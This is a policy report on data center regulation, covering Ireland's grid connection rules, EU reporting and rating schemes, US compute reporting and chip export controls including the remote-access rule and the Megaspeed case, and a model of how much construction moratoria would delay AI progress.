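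Growth in data centers' electricity use did slow, from about 1,260 gigawatt-hours in 2022 to 690 in 2025. The halt may have contributed, since fewer new sites were starting up, but the figures aren't enough to tell how many companies would have built in Ireland without it. CRU cites a forecast that data centers will use 31% of the country's electricity by 2034, based on demand already under contract. A moratorium in an American state could also be slow to affect electricity use.

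By December 2022, companies had approached EirGrid with plans for about 21 data centers outside greater Dublin, 16 of them large, according to Capacity's *21 new data centres planned outside of Dublin, report says* (2022). Few of them seem to have been built. Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026) reports that 97% of Ireland's data centers were still in Dublin more than three years later. The new sites needed power from the same national system, so companies that moved away from the capital still had to meet the regulator's criteria.

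### What Ireland put in place of the halt

On December 12, 2025, the regulator replaced its 2021 direction with a policy meant to give new data centers a clear way to connect to the grid. It exempts sites with a maximum connection below 1 megavolt-ampere (MVA), a unit roughly equal to a megawatt. Sites between 1 and 10 MVA must have enough generation on site to cover their full demand. Larger sites must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that can match their maximum demand, and its electricity must be sold into the wholesale market so that the whole system benefits. These larger sites can't start drawing power until that equipment is ready.

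Every data center of 1 MVA or more must also get at least 80% of its annual electricity from additional renewable projects in Ireland. It has six years to comply after its connection goes live. Wind and solar farms that already have contracts under state support schemes don't count.

A data center with a 100 MW connection that runs at an average of 80 MW would need at least 100 MW of dependable generation or storage. In practice it would need somewhat more, because the rules discount each plant's capacity for times when it is unavailable. It would also need about 560 gigawatt-hours of renewable electricity a year. If a wind farm produces a third of its maximum output on average, the company would have to build or sign contracts for roughly 190 MW of new wind capacity.

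If a data center breaks these rules, the grid operator can reduce the size of its connection or stop guaranteeing its supply. Matheson expects such penalties to be temporary, but the regulator didn't state this in its decision. The policy also makes the required power plants harder to finance, because they can bid only for one-year contracts in the market that pays generators to be available. Other new plants normally get ten-year contracts.

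The new policy hasn't reopened Dublin to new data centers, because the local network can't safely take the generators that the policy requires. When a fault occurs on a power line, nearby generators feed a surge of current into it, which circuit breakers must be strong enough to interrupt. Dublin's network is already close to the limit of what its breakers can handle. EirGrid considers the region "fully constrained" until it can build more high-voltage lines.

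EirGrid thinks the networks around Galway, Limerick and Cork could take a combined 150 to 300 MW of new data centers, but probably not before the mid-2030s. Developers have expressed interest in another 6 GW, at least 20 times as much. Even that 150 to 300 MW depends on fixing a problem with existing data centers, which sometimes cut their demand abruptly when the voltage fluctuates. On a small island grid, this can disturb the whole system.

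Ireland's halt has therefore ended officially but continues in practice for most developers, even though the government wants more data centers. Its Large Energy User Action Plan, announced in January 2026, aims to put them close to renewable power, especially after 2030. Unlike a purely political moratorium, one caused by a shortage of grid capacity will last until someone builds the missing equipment, even if the government changes its mind.

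The requirement to generate power on site has also moved some of the strain to the gas network. The Irish regulator, CRU, names data centers and electricity generators as the main sources of new gas demand. It proposes that large new industrial gas customers accept supply that can be interrupted, with an exception for some gas-fired power plants.

### The European Union's reporting duty

The EU has required data centers to report more information but has not limited how many of them companies can build. The reporting duty was added to the Energy Efficiency Directive in 2023, and the European Commission describes it as a way to build an evidence base. In March 2024, the Commission adopted detailed rules on what operators must report. The rules set up a European database for this information, according to Arthur Cox's *Data Centres EU consults on regulation for rating sustainability* (2026).

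Operators first reported in 2024, and the European Commission published an analysis of their data in July 2025. The Commission's public dashboard shows only aggregated figures, so residents can't use it to look up the water or electricity use of a nearby data center. Operators have worried about giving their data even to the database, and DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* (2026) says the reporting duty has raised several difficulties, most notably over confidential and commercially sensitive information.

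The next step is a mandatory rating and electronic label for each data center, based on data that operators already report. When the European Commission (2026) asked for comments on a first draft in March, it planned to adopt the scheme by the end of June. It instead published a revised draft on July 2, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026). The label would help customers and governments compare sites, but a data center with a poor rating could keep operating.

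Minimum standards would go further but are at an earlier stage. In June 2026, the Commission said it would develop energy-efficiency standards for new and existing data centers, after first assessing by 2027 whether and where they are needed. The Irish Times' *EU plans energy standards for data centres* (2026) reports that capacity in the EU could grow from 12 GW in 2025 to 28 GW by 2030. More than half of the 2030 total would be new, and companies will build some of it before the standards exist. It therefore matters that the standards include existing sites, although improving a finished building costs more than changing a design.

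The Commission is also considering minimum standards for water use. Through its Cloud and AI Development Act, it aims to triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years, according to Jones Day's *Green Data Centers Pioneering Energy Efficiency and Sustainability in the EU* (2026). Developers whose projects use energy and water efficiently would get simpler permits and possibly state aid. This resembles BAAJA's combination of faster permits and stricter cost rules, and it suggests that European officials see efficiency rules as a condition for growth.

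### From the first warning to the first rule

In Ireland, three years and three months passed between EirGrid's warning and the direction that stopped new connections. Binding connection terms for data centers came ten months after the warning, in June 2019, but they were not designed to keep data centers off the grid. Most of the time before the direction was spent trying milder measures. After consulting the industry, the regulator took less than five months to issue the direction, without waiting for a new law. American utility commissions can also act under existing powers, so an electricity shortage could lead to restrictions faster than a dispute that a legislature has to settle.

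Singapore's pause and the EU's reporting duty have no comparable starting date. The table also includes only governments that eventually acted, so it can't show how often officials warn about data centers and then do nothing, which limits its use in forecasting.

| Place | First official warning | First binding rule | Years between them | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | No clear date before the pause | Pause on new data centers, 2019 | Unknown | A quota: about 80 MW awarded in 2023 and at least 200 MW offered from December 2025 |
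| Ireland | August 2018 | Limits on new connections, November 2021 (milder connection terms in June 2019) | 3.3 (0.8 to the milder terms) | Connections allowed since December 2025 with on-site or nearby generation and 80% renewable power; Dublin still closed in May 2026 |
| European Union | No clear date | Reporting duty, 2023 | Unknown | First reports in 2024; rating scheme still a draft in July 2026; assessment of minimum standards due by 2027 |

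## Have governments regulated the computing done inside data centers?

Singapore and Ireland restricted data centers because of the land and power they use, regardless of what the servers were used for. The United States has regulated the computing itself, but mainly for American chips sent abroad. A federal requirement to report large domestic AI computing clusters lasted less than 15 months.

### Why regulators count chips

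A government could try to gain some control over AI by regulating data, algorithms, finished models or chips. Data, algorithms and models are files that people can copy and send anywhere, but a chip is a physical object that a seller can refuse to ship. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) sets out the main case for regulating compute, which starts from this difference.

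Chips have other advantages for a regulator. Training a large model often takes thousands of them in one building, and a building that uses so much power is hard to hide. Officials can measure and verify computing power much more easily than the quality of an algorithm. Only a few companies can design the chips, manufacture them or build the machines that print their circuits, so a government can reach most of the supply through them.

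A government that knows where the large clusters are can tell who could train the most advanced models before anyone trains them. If it also controls who gets the chips, it can influence which systems companies build. It learns much less from a zoning file, which may show only that somebody wants 150 MW of power.

Compute is an indirect measure of what a model can do. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to computing thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. One problem with a fixed threshold is that a new model below it can eventually match an older one above it, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations.

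Restricting access to chips has also proved harder than the argument implies. In the mid-2020s, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Even if a government counts every chip that leaves a factory, it may not know who is using them two years later.

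### The duty to report large clusters

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power (Federal Register, 2023).

The duty covered machines in a single data center, connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, that could theoretically perform 10^20 (100 billion billion) operations per second for training AI. Companies developing powerful models also had to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. This second duty began at 10^26 operations in total for most models and at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

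A cluster just large enough to be reportable could train a reportable model in roughly a month. At its theoretical maximum speed, the cluster would perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for models, in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Real training runs fall well short of that speed, and at 40% of it the training would take about 29 days.

Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president collect information about the industries that supply national defense. In the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), Commerce argued that because makers of military equipment already use AI models, the government needs to know how many American companies can develop advanced ones and whether the models are reliable and secure. It said the government also needs to prepare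 the defense industry for adversaries who use them. The argument is easier to accept for a count of chips than for test results on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but Commerce claimed authority to collect both.

The Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop powerful AI models, so a firm that only rented out a large cluster may never have had to answer.

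In September 2024, Commerce proposed to replace the survey with quarterly reports. Companies would report their activities for the past quarter and their plans for the next six months, then answer any follow-up questions within 30 days. A company that sold its cluster would have to keep filing until it had sent seven reports confirming that nothing had changed, which would take almost two years. The government would keep the information confidential, whereas the House bill would have the EPA publish data centers' environmental reports.

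The quarterly rule never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still listed it as unfinished in mid-November. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office. He could end the duty without Congress because Biden had created it without a new law. The revocation didn't change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could restore the duty the same way if Congress keeps renewing the powers it relies on.

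### What the threshold means in megawatts

The 2023 order measured computing clusters in operations per second, a unit that no zoning board or utility uses. Converting its threshold into megawatts shows which of the building laws would have covered the same data centers.

Nvidia's H100 was a leading AI chip when Biden signed the order. Its speed depends on precision, meaning how many bits the chip uses to store each number. At 16 bits, a common format for training, an H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, so a cluster needs about 100,000 of them to reach 10^20. Each chip is rated at 700 watts. If the rest of the server, the network and the cooling double that to 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the cluster needs about 140 MW.

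At 8 bits, an H100 works about twice as fast. The same threshold then requires 50,000 chips and 70 MW. The order counted "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying a precision, so a company could have argued for either figure. Nvidia's later B200 is faster still, and although each chip draws more power, it performs more operations for every watt:

| Chip and precision | Operations per second, per chip | Chips needed for 10^20 | Power per chip, with servers and cooling | Power for the cluster |
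|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1 × 10^15 | 100,000 | 1.4 kW | 140 MW |
| H100, 8-bit | 2 × 10^15 | 50,000 | 1.4 kW | 70 MW |
| B200, 16-bit | 2.25 × 10^15 | 44,000 | 2 kW | About 90 MW |
| B200, 8-bit | 4.5 × 10^15 | 22,000 | 2 kW | About 45 MW |

The chip speeds are rounded from Nvidia's specifications and exclude sparsity, a shortcut that can double the advertised figure. The allowance for servers and cooling is rough, and a less efficient building would need more power.

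New York's bill, Governor Hochul's order and the Ratepayer Protection Act set power thresholds of 20, 50 and 100 MW, respectively. A 2025 White House permitting order also uses 100 MW but counts only new demand dedicated to AI. A cluster of H100s that just met the 2023 computing threshold, with performance measured at 16 bits, would exceed all three power thresholds. A cluster of B200s that just met it at 8 bits would exceed only the 20 MW threshold.

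The building laws cover many AI data centers that the reporting duty would have missed. A 20 MW site filled with H100s holds about 14,000 of them, a seventh of the number needed to reach the reporting threshold at 16-bit precision. As chips improve, a limit in megawatts allows more computing, and a limit in operations applies to smaller buildings.

### Identity checks for cloud customers

A company can train a model on chips rented from a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft, so Biden's order also directed Commerce to propose rules for American providers with foreign customers. A provider would have to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, a model counted if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster of the reportable size.

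Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have to check who their customers were and record each foreign customer's name, address, source of payment and login IP addresses. Banks have similar duties to identify account holders.

Biden based these rules on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. The Commerce Department proposed the rules in January 2024 but had not made them final when Trump took office a year later, so the checks never took effect.

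Even if the rule had been finalized, it would have left a large gap, because it applied only to American cloud providers and their resellers. A Chinese company could still have rented American chips from an independent data center in Malaysia.

### The AI diffusion rule

In its last week, the Biden administration tried to control which countries could get advanced AI chips. The AI diffusion rule, published on January 15, 2025, required a license to export the chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the destination. Companies in 18 allied countries could buy as many as they wanted. The US would almost always refuse exports to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) reports that every other country had a default allocation of 790 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP, which it could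 double by making security commitments to the United States.

TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 2,000 trillion at 8 bits, so its TPP is about 16,000 either way. Accounting for bits removes most of the ambiguity in the 2023 order. The default allocation comes to about 49,000 H100s, enough for one data center of roughly 70 MW.

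Companies that wanted to build more could apply for authorization as a trusted data center operator. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes two versions. A company from the United States or certain allies could get a single approval to build in most of the world. It then had to keep at least 75% of its advanced chips in the United States and certain allied countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. Other companies could get approval for particular locations, up to a set size. Both kinds of company had to meet security and reporting conditions. By tying access to chips to security, the rule would have given the US government influence over data centers it had no power to zone.

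The diffusion rule also restricted exports of the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of unpublished AI models trained with 10^26 or more operations, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025).

Companies didn't have to comply with most of the rule until May 15, 2025. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally remained in place until November 2026 but was never enforced. Unlike the reporting duty, the rule was based on an export statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. But Congress had left the details to the Commerce Department, so the new administration could abandon them as easily as it had revoked Biden's order.

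### Renting restricted chips abroad

The gap that the cloud proposal left became important as the United States tightened its controls on China. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of American AI chips, and data centers there sold computing to Chinese companies. Most companies understood the export rules to allow this because the chips never entered China.

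The Commerce Department has tried to stop remote access to advanced chips through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. A company now needs a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center will provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries.

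The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. With servers and cooling, that many chips would need only about 1 MW. A data center could be too small for any of the building laws with a 20 MW threshold and still need a federal license because of who rents its chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold "notably low" and notes that the diffusion rule's exception for small orders let a customer buy more than twice as much.

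The duty continues after the sale. If a Malaysian operator buys 5,000 H100s to serve a local bank and later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer, it then needs a license, although no chip has moved. It would still need one if it rented out 400 in one data center and 400 in another, provided the two share work as a single system. The 2023 order, by contrast, counted only machines in the same data center.

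Chip exporters are also expected to keep records of how a data center checks who owns the companies it serves, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data center's operator won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping. The rule exempts computing used only to recommend products or content, such as suggesting the next video on a social media site, but the exporter must file a report to use the exemption.

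Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027 (90 days) to get a license. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that Commerce is taking comments until January 19, so it could still change the rule.

Shipments of the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license regardless of intended use, because the Commerce Department sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Customers with American parent companies are exempt if the supplier reports each month what it sent and to whom. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a license, with a narrower exception for approved companies.

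It is unclear whether Commerce has the legal authority for the part about renting. It had previously advised that providing computing power was not an export, since the provider doesn't send the customer any equipment, software or technology. WilmerHale doubts that the 2018 statute clearly allows Commerce to regulate the service. The department had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it the authority. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law.

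Commerce also claims that some of these rentals have been illegal since October 2023, when it restricted exports to other countries "for an entity" based in China. Morrison Foerster calls the department's claims about past deals contestable. They seem hard to reconcile with its earlier advice, and a company facing a penalty would have good reason to challenge them in court. The license requirement for the five countries is much safer from legal challenge, because it controls shipments of equipment, as export rules ordinarily do.

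The administration appears to have been divided over the rule. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), Commerce credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule and directing its release, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement between agencies. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.)

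The new control applies to chips sent abroad, so it puts no similar duty on data centers in the United States. Malaysia's government may soon know more about its data centers than the US government knows about American ones. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that operators there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports.

### Megaspeed and the problem of enforcement

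Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how hard it can be to find out where restricted chips end up. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, which relays a 2025 New York Times investigation, reports that Megaspeed began in 2023 as the offshore unit of a Chinese gaming company and spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia chips. It allegedly made the chips available to Chinese companies or sent them on to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls.

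The American investigation began in 2024. Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, and a month later Nvidia put the company on an internal "no-sell" list, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. The government didn't impose its own restriction until almost a year and a half later. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce agents had spent months on the case when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the Justice Department then took it over. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

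The case became a national scandal on October 29, 2026, when The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. China called the accusation groundless. Huang resigned on November 12, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later.

On the day he returned, Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Companies on it need a license for American exports and seldom get one. *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* reports that the department also listed a Singapore unit of the Chinese technology company Alibaba and five other firms. The department cited a significant risk that they would divert chips, which is a lower standard than proof that they had done so. Alibaba denies diverting any chips.

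Before it listed Megaspeed, the US Commerce Department had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Republican Senator Pete Ricketts demanded to know why Megaspeed's listing had taken so long. The listing restricts what the company can buy next but doesn't recover the chips it already has. A strict rule on compute can have little effect for years if the agency in charge is slow to act.

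### The chip bills in Congress

The scandal strengthened support for putting chip controls into law instead of leaving them to the Commerce Department. Many lawmakers distrust how the department has used its discretion. In December 2025, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues, citing licensing records released by a House committee chair. If each chip draws as much power as an H100, they would fill about 1.2 GW of data centers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped sending H200s to China.

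The **AI OVERWATCH Act** started as a way for Congress to review such approvals. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that a House committee approved it 42 to 2 in January. The Commerce Department would have had to notify Congress at least 30 days before granting certain licenses, and Congress could have blocked them with a joint resolution. Such a resolution normally needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, so the bill would have been a weak check on an administration that wanted to allow a sale.

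The revised version is stricter. It would ban sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad. That could settle some of the doubts about Commerce's authority over renting. Lau and colleagues describe the ban as permanent, but Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that it would last at least 18 months.

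The **Chip Security Act** would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location of advanced chips sent abroad or to monitor the inventory. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but Nvidia weakened that objection when it later announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use Nvidia's software for locating chips. Tracking would help investigators with a case like Megaspeed only if the chips had moved. It would not reveal that a chip in Malaysia was training a model for a Chinese company, because the chip would correctly show up in Malaysia.

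Both bills may pass as part of the annual defense bill, along with the MATCH Act, which would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. Unnamed people told Eastland that Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott agreed on December 3 to include them, and that his was the last approval needed to do so. The final text was not yet public, and Congress still had to vote on it. The defense bill has passed every year for half a century, but provisions can be dropped before it does. In 2025, Nvidia and the White House kept another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, out of the bill.

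If the bills pass, a future administration could not end their restrictions simply by withdrawing a regulation. None of the earlier American measures had that protection:

| Measure | Legal basis | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report large clusters | Executive order under the Defense Production Act | October 30, 2023, to January 20, 2025; quarterly reports never began |
| Identity checks for cloud customers | Executive order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Proposed in January 2024; not final when Trump took office |
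| AI diffusion rule | Commerce regulation under the Export Control Reform Act | January 2025 to November 2026; never enforced |
| Remote-access rule | Commerce regulation under the same act, with its authority in dispute | In force since November 19, 2026 |
| AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security Acts | Would be statutes | Awaiting the defense bill in early December 2026 |

### Laws that count the operations used in training

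Some laws cover AI developers based on how much compute they use to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26. Covered developers have duties such as managing severe risks and reporting serious safety incidents.

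These laws regulate AI developers rather than data center operators. If a developer rents a 200 MW campus in Texas to train a model above the thresholds, the developer may have duties under all three laws, but the company that owns the campus has none. The same would be true if the campus were in another state, and the EU's requirements apply to models offered in Europe wherever they were trained. A company such as Google, which both runs data centers and develops AI, has to comply because of its models, and would still have to if it rented all its chips.

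## Would limits on data centers change the course of AI development?

Most officials who restrict data centers want to protect neighbors or electricity customers, but some supporters of a halt also want to slow AI down. When Senator Sanders announced his moratorium bill in March 2026, he said it would "give us the time" to work out how to make AI safe, according to Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026). Representative Ocasio-Cortez wanted construction to stop until the country could deal with the "existential harm" AI poses to society, according to a press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

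Some people who share their worries about AI disagree with them about data centers. Purser opposes the bill, and Masley thinks the backlash against data centers is neutral or somewhat harmful for AI safety.

### How much time a ban would buy

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan estimates that a one-year ban in a single state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, according to Masley. The estimate assumes that nobody builds the blocked data centers elsewhere. Masley considers that unrealistic, so he would expect an even shorter delay.

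A simple model, which is the author's own and not Narayanan's, shows how a year-long ban could cost only hours. Suppose the computing capacity available for AI grows by a factor of g each year, and a ban removes a fraction f of one year's additions. Capacity that starts the year at 1 would normally end it at g, but with the ban it ends at g − (g − 1)f. The delay is the time capacity then needs to reach g at its usual rate of growth:

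delay in years = ln(g / (g − (g − 1)f)) / ln g

If data center capacity triples each year, 100 units would grow to 300 in a year without a ban. A ban that removes 1% of the 200 added units would leave 298, and at the same growth rate capacity would reach 300 about 53 hours later.

Tripling is an assumption, but the result isn't very sensitive to it. *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing's Biggest Gift* (Lacalle, 2026) cites a report from China's industry ministry that the country's AI computing capacity grew by 146% in a year, or about 2.5-fold. At that rate, the same ban would cause a delay of about 58 hours.

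The share of new capacity that a ban removes matters much more. In this model, a ban would produce Narayanan's 5 to 10 hours if it removed 0.1% to 0.2% of the year's new capacity. That share could be about right for a state with few large projects. New York has not been among the most active markets for hyperscale data centers, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York’s AI Data Center Moratorium*.

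The Daily Upside's *The Lone Star State of Data Centers After Historic Texas Midterms* reports that Governor Abbott's September halt on permits put almost a fifth of the 253 GW national data center pipeline at risk of delay. But a pipeline includes many projects that companies have only announced. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* cites an estimate that Texas has about 25 GW under construction, which a pause on new permits would not affect.

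The estimated effect is far smaller when it is based on a forecast of which data centers will actually open. Abbott's permit halt ended on November 17, and Governor-elect Hinojosa has promised a new one starting in January. If the new halt lasts until new rules take effect in September 2027, it will delay about 3 GW of capacity, according to Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026). The firm's forecast implies that about 36 GW will open nationwide in each of 2027 and 2028, so the halt would affect about 8% of a year's additions.

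Local bans have removed even less capacity. More than 300 bans had delayed only three projects, totaling 2.3 GW (Tom's Hardware, *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*). Lacalle says that local opposition blocked or delayed about $198 billion of projects in the first half of 2026. Both figures could be right, because opponents can also make a company withdraw before any ban passes, and a blocked proposal may have been years from opening.

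Investors expected more disruption after the midterms. The venture capitalist Brad Gerstner said that 25% to 35% of the next year's construction could be at risk, according to Hindustan Times' *The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America’s AI Boom*. The table applies the formula to these figures, with g = 3:

| Share of one year's additions removed | Example | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | A state with very few new data centers | 5 hours |
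| 1% | A state with a modest share of construction | 53 hours |
| 6% | Projects that local bans have delayed (2.3 GW of the 38 GW expected in 2027) | 2 weeks |
| 8% | A Texas permit pause until September 2027 | 19 days |
| 25–35% | Gerstner's estimate of construction at risk | 2 to 3 months |
| 100% | No new capacity in the United States for a year | 1 year |

The last four rows count only American capacity. The United States received 78% of the world's newly acquired AI computing in the first half of 2026, according to Lacalle. If a national halt removed that share of the world's additions for a year, the worldwide delay would be about eight months.

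The model probably overstates the effect of short bans. It treats delayed capacity as permanently lost, while Rystad Energy expects most of it to open by the end of 2030. The model also assumes that the ban is what delays a project, but The Week's *Data centers* describes shortages of workers, gas turbines and grid capacity, and cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned capacity may be built in the near term. If a project would have waited two years for a turbine anyway, a one-year permit pause may not delay it.

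The model also measures computing power rather than AI progress. A construction ban doesn't stop work on better algorithms, but researchers need computing power to test new methods. A national halt of several years would therefore slow that work too, and could cause a longer delay than the formula suggests.

### Where the blocked data centers would go

Masley thinks most state and local opposition will only change where companies build. Training mostly requires power and empty land, and when one county rejects a project, others usually compete for it. The Manhattan Institute's *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums* likewise says governments' control over data centers is largely an illusion, because if one state refuses a data center, another will accept it.

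The AI Now Institute agrees that projects move but concludes that the halt should be national. Its *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line, where it still affected the same people's air and water. A town that acts alone gives up the tax revenue and may get the pollution anyway. A national halt would prevent such moves, so relocation within the country is a good argument against relying on local bans but not against the Sanders bill.

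Purser argues that a national halt would push construction abroad, as she thinks Singapore's pause did. She notes in Asterisk that Middle Eastern capacity could grow from 1 GW to 3.3 GW in five years. Data centers built abroad might operate under weaker environmental standards, and the United States would lose the influence that comes from having them on its territory.

Her figures also show how hard it would be to replace American construction quickly. The Middle East's increase over five years, 2.3 GW, is about 6% of what Rystad Energy expects the United States to add in one year. Other countries could build faster if American companies brought them more money, but they would still need power plants and grid connections. A national halt would probably keep most of its delaying effect for the first year or two, but relocation would become a bigger problem the longer the halt lasted.

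The Sanders bill's export ban is meant to keep the chips from leaving the country. Few countries would be exempt, because to qualify they would need laws covering matters such as union jobs and community vetoes. Purser objects to using America's control over chips to impose domestic labor and environmental policies on other countries. She would rather use it to negotiate agreements on AI safety, before export controls push other countries into making better chips of their own. Her objection to the bill's conditions is sound, but Congress could write an export control whose conditions concerned only AI safety.

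China is the harder case because it can make some chips itself. When the bill appeared, Democratic senator John Fetterman called a moratorium "China First" and fellow Democrat Mark Warner called it "idiocy", Reason reports. Lacalle argues that how fast each country adds capacity matters more than America's existing lead, and that China can finish a 100 MW data center in under a year, about half the time it takes in the United States.

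Lacalle's own figures suggest that a short halt would not end the American lead. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If American capacity stopped growing and China's kept growing at 146% a year, China would need a little over two years to catch up. This estimate is rough because the Chinese ministry and the source of the global shares may count computing differently. China's capacity might also grow more slowly, since Lacalle identifies access to advanced chips as its main constraint. A one-year halt with strict export controls therefore looks much less dangerous than the bill's open-ended halt.

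### Existing data centers and the few that train models

A ban on new construction leaves existing data centers running, and their owners can still replace old chips with better ones. In a data center that draws 140 MW, an operator could replace about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips with 70,000 of the newer B200s. This would raise the data center's computing capacity at 16-bit precision by more than half without increasing its power use.

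The Sanders bill might change the course of AI development because it covers upgrades as well as construction. Heffernan's *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* describes it as applying to existing AI data centers too, whoever owns them. If "upgrading" includes replacing chips, the bill would come close to freezing American computing capacity. If the term covers only the building and its power supply, capacity would keep growing, though more slowly.

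Masley's more serious objection is that most restrictions affect the wrong data centers. He estimates that companies train their most capable models at perhaps a dozen campuses, often far from angry neighbors, and he knows of no local ban that has blocked one. The bans mostly affect sites that would answer the public's queries. AI then becomes slower and more expensive for ordinary users while companies keep training more capable models. The public also gets less direct experience of what those models can do, and Masley considers that experience the easiest way to understand why AI could be dangerous.

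A company short of computing can serve fewer customers and keep training, which would make Masley's problem worse. But customers' payments help fund the next model, so a shortage that lasted for years would eventually reduce training too. A restriction on a new training campus would affect training more directly. OpenAI has a large project under construction in Texas and plans another in Georgia, and both states have elected governors who campaigned on a pause.

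Masley also takes AI companies' modest spending against the backlash as a sign that they aren't very worried. That inference has looked weaker since the midterms. The morning after the vote, OpenAI's leaders were discussing whether to lower expectations for the next year's capacity, according to a person familiar with the conversation cited in an article Hindustan Times carried. Anthropic had already warned investors in a filing that moratoria could delay or prevent facilities it needs. Companies list many unlikely risks in such filings, but OpenAI's discussion suggests a more immediate concern.

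Restrictions could make training harder to monitor. Masley points out that frontier models (the most capable ones) currently need a few enormous campuses, which are easy to find. A 25 MW cap gives developers a reason to split a large campus into several smaller sites. The 2023 federal reporting requirement counted only machines within one data center, so a split campus might have escaped it. For now, developers have good technical reasons to keep training chips close together, but rules on computing should still count connected sites as one cluster.

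### What to do with the time

Purser asks what Congress would do during a moratorium. She wants a government AI safety institute with the power to require tests of frontier models, and legal protection for workers who report dangers. Neither would require stopping construction. Brookings' *data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* similarly argues that local pauses work only if officials use them to gather data, make projects more transparent and bring legislators, companies and residents together.

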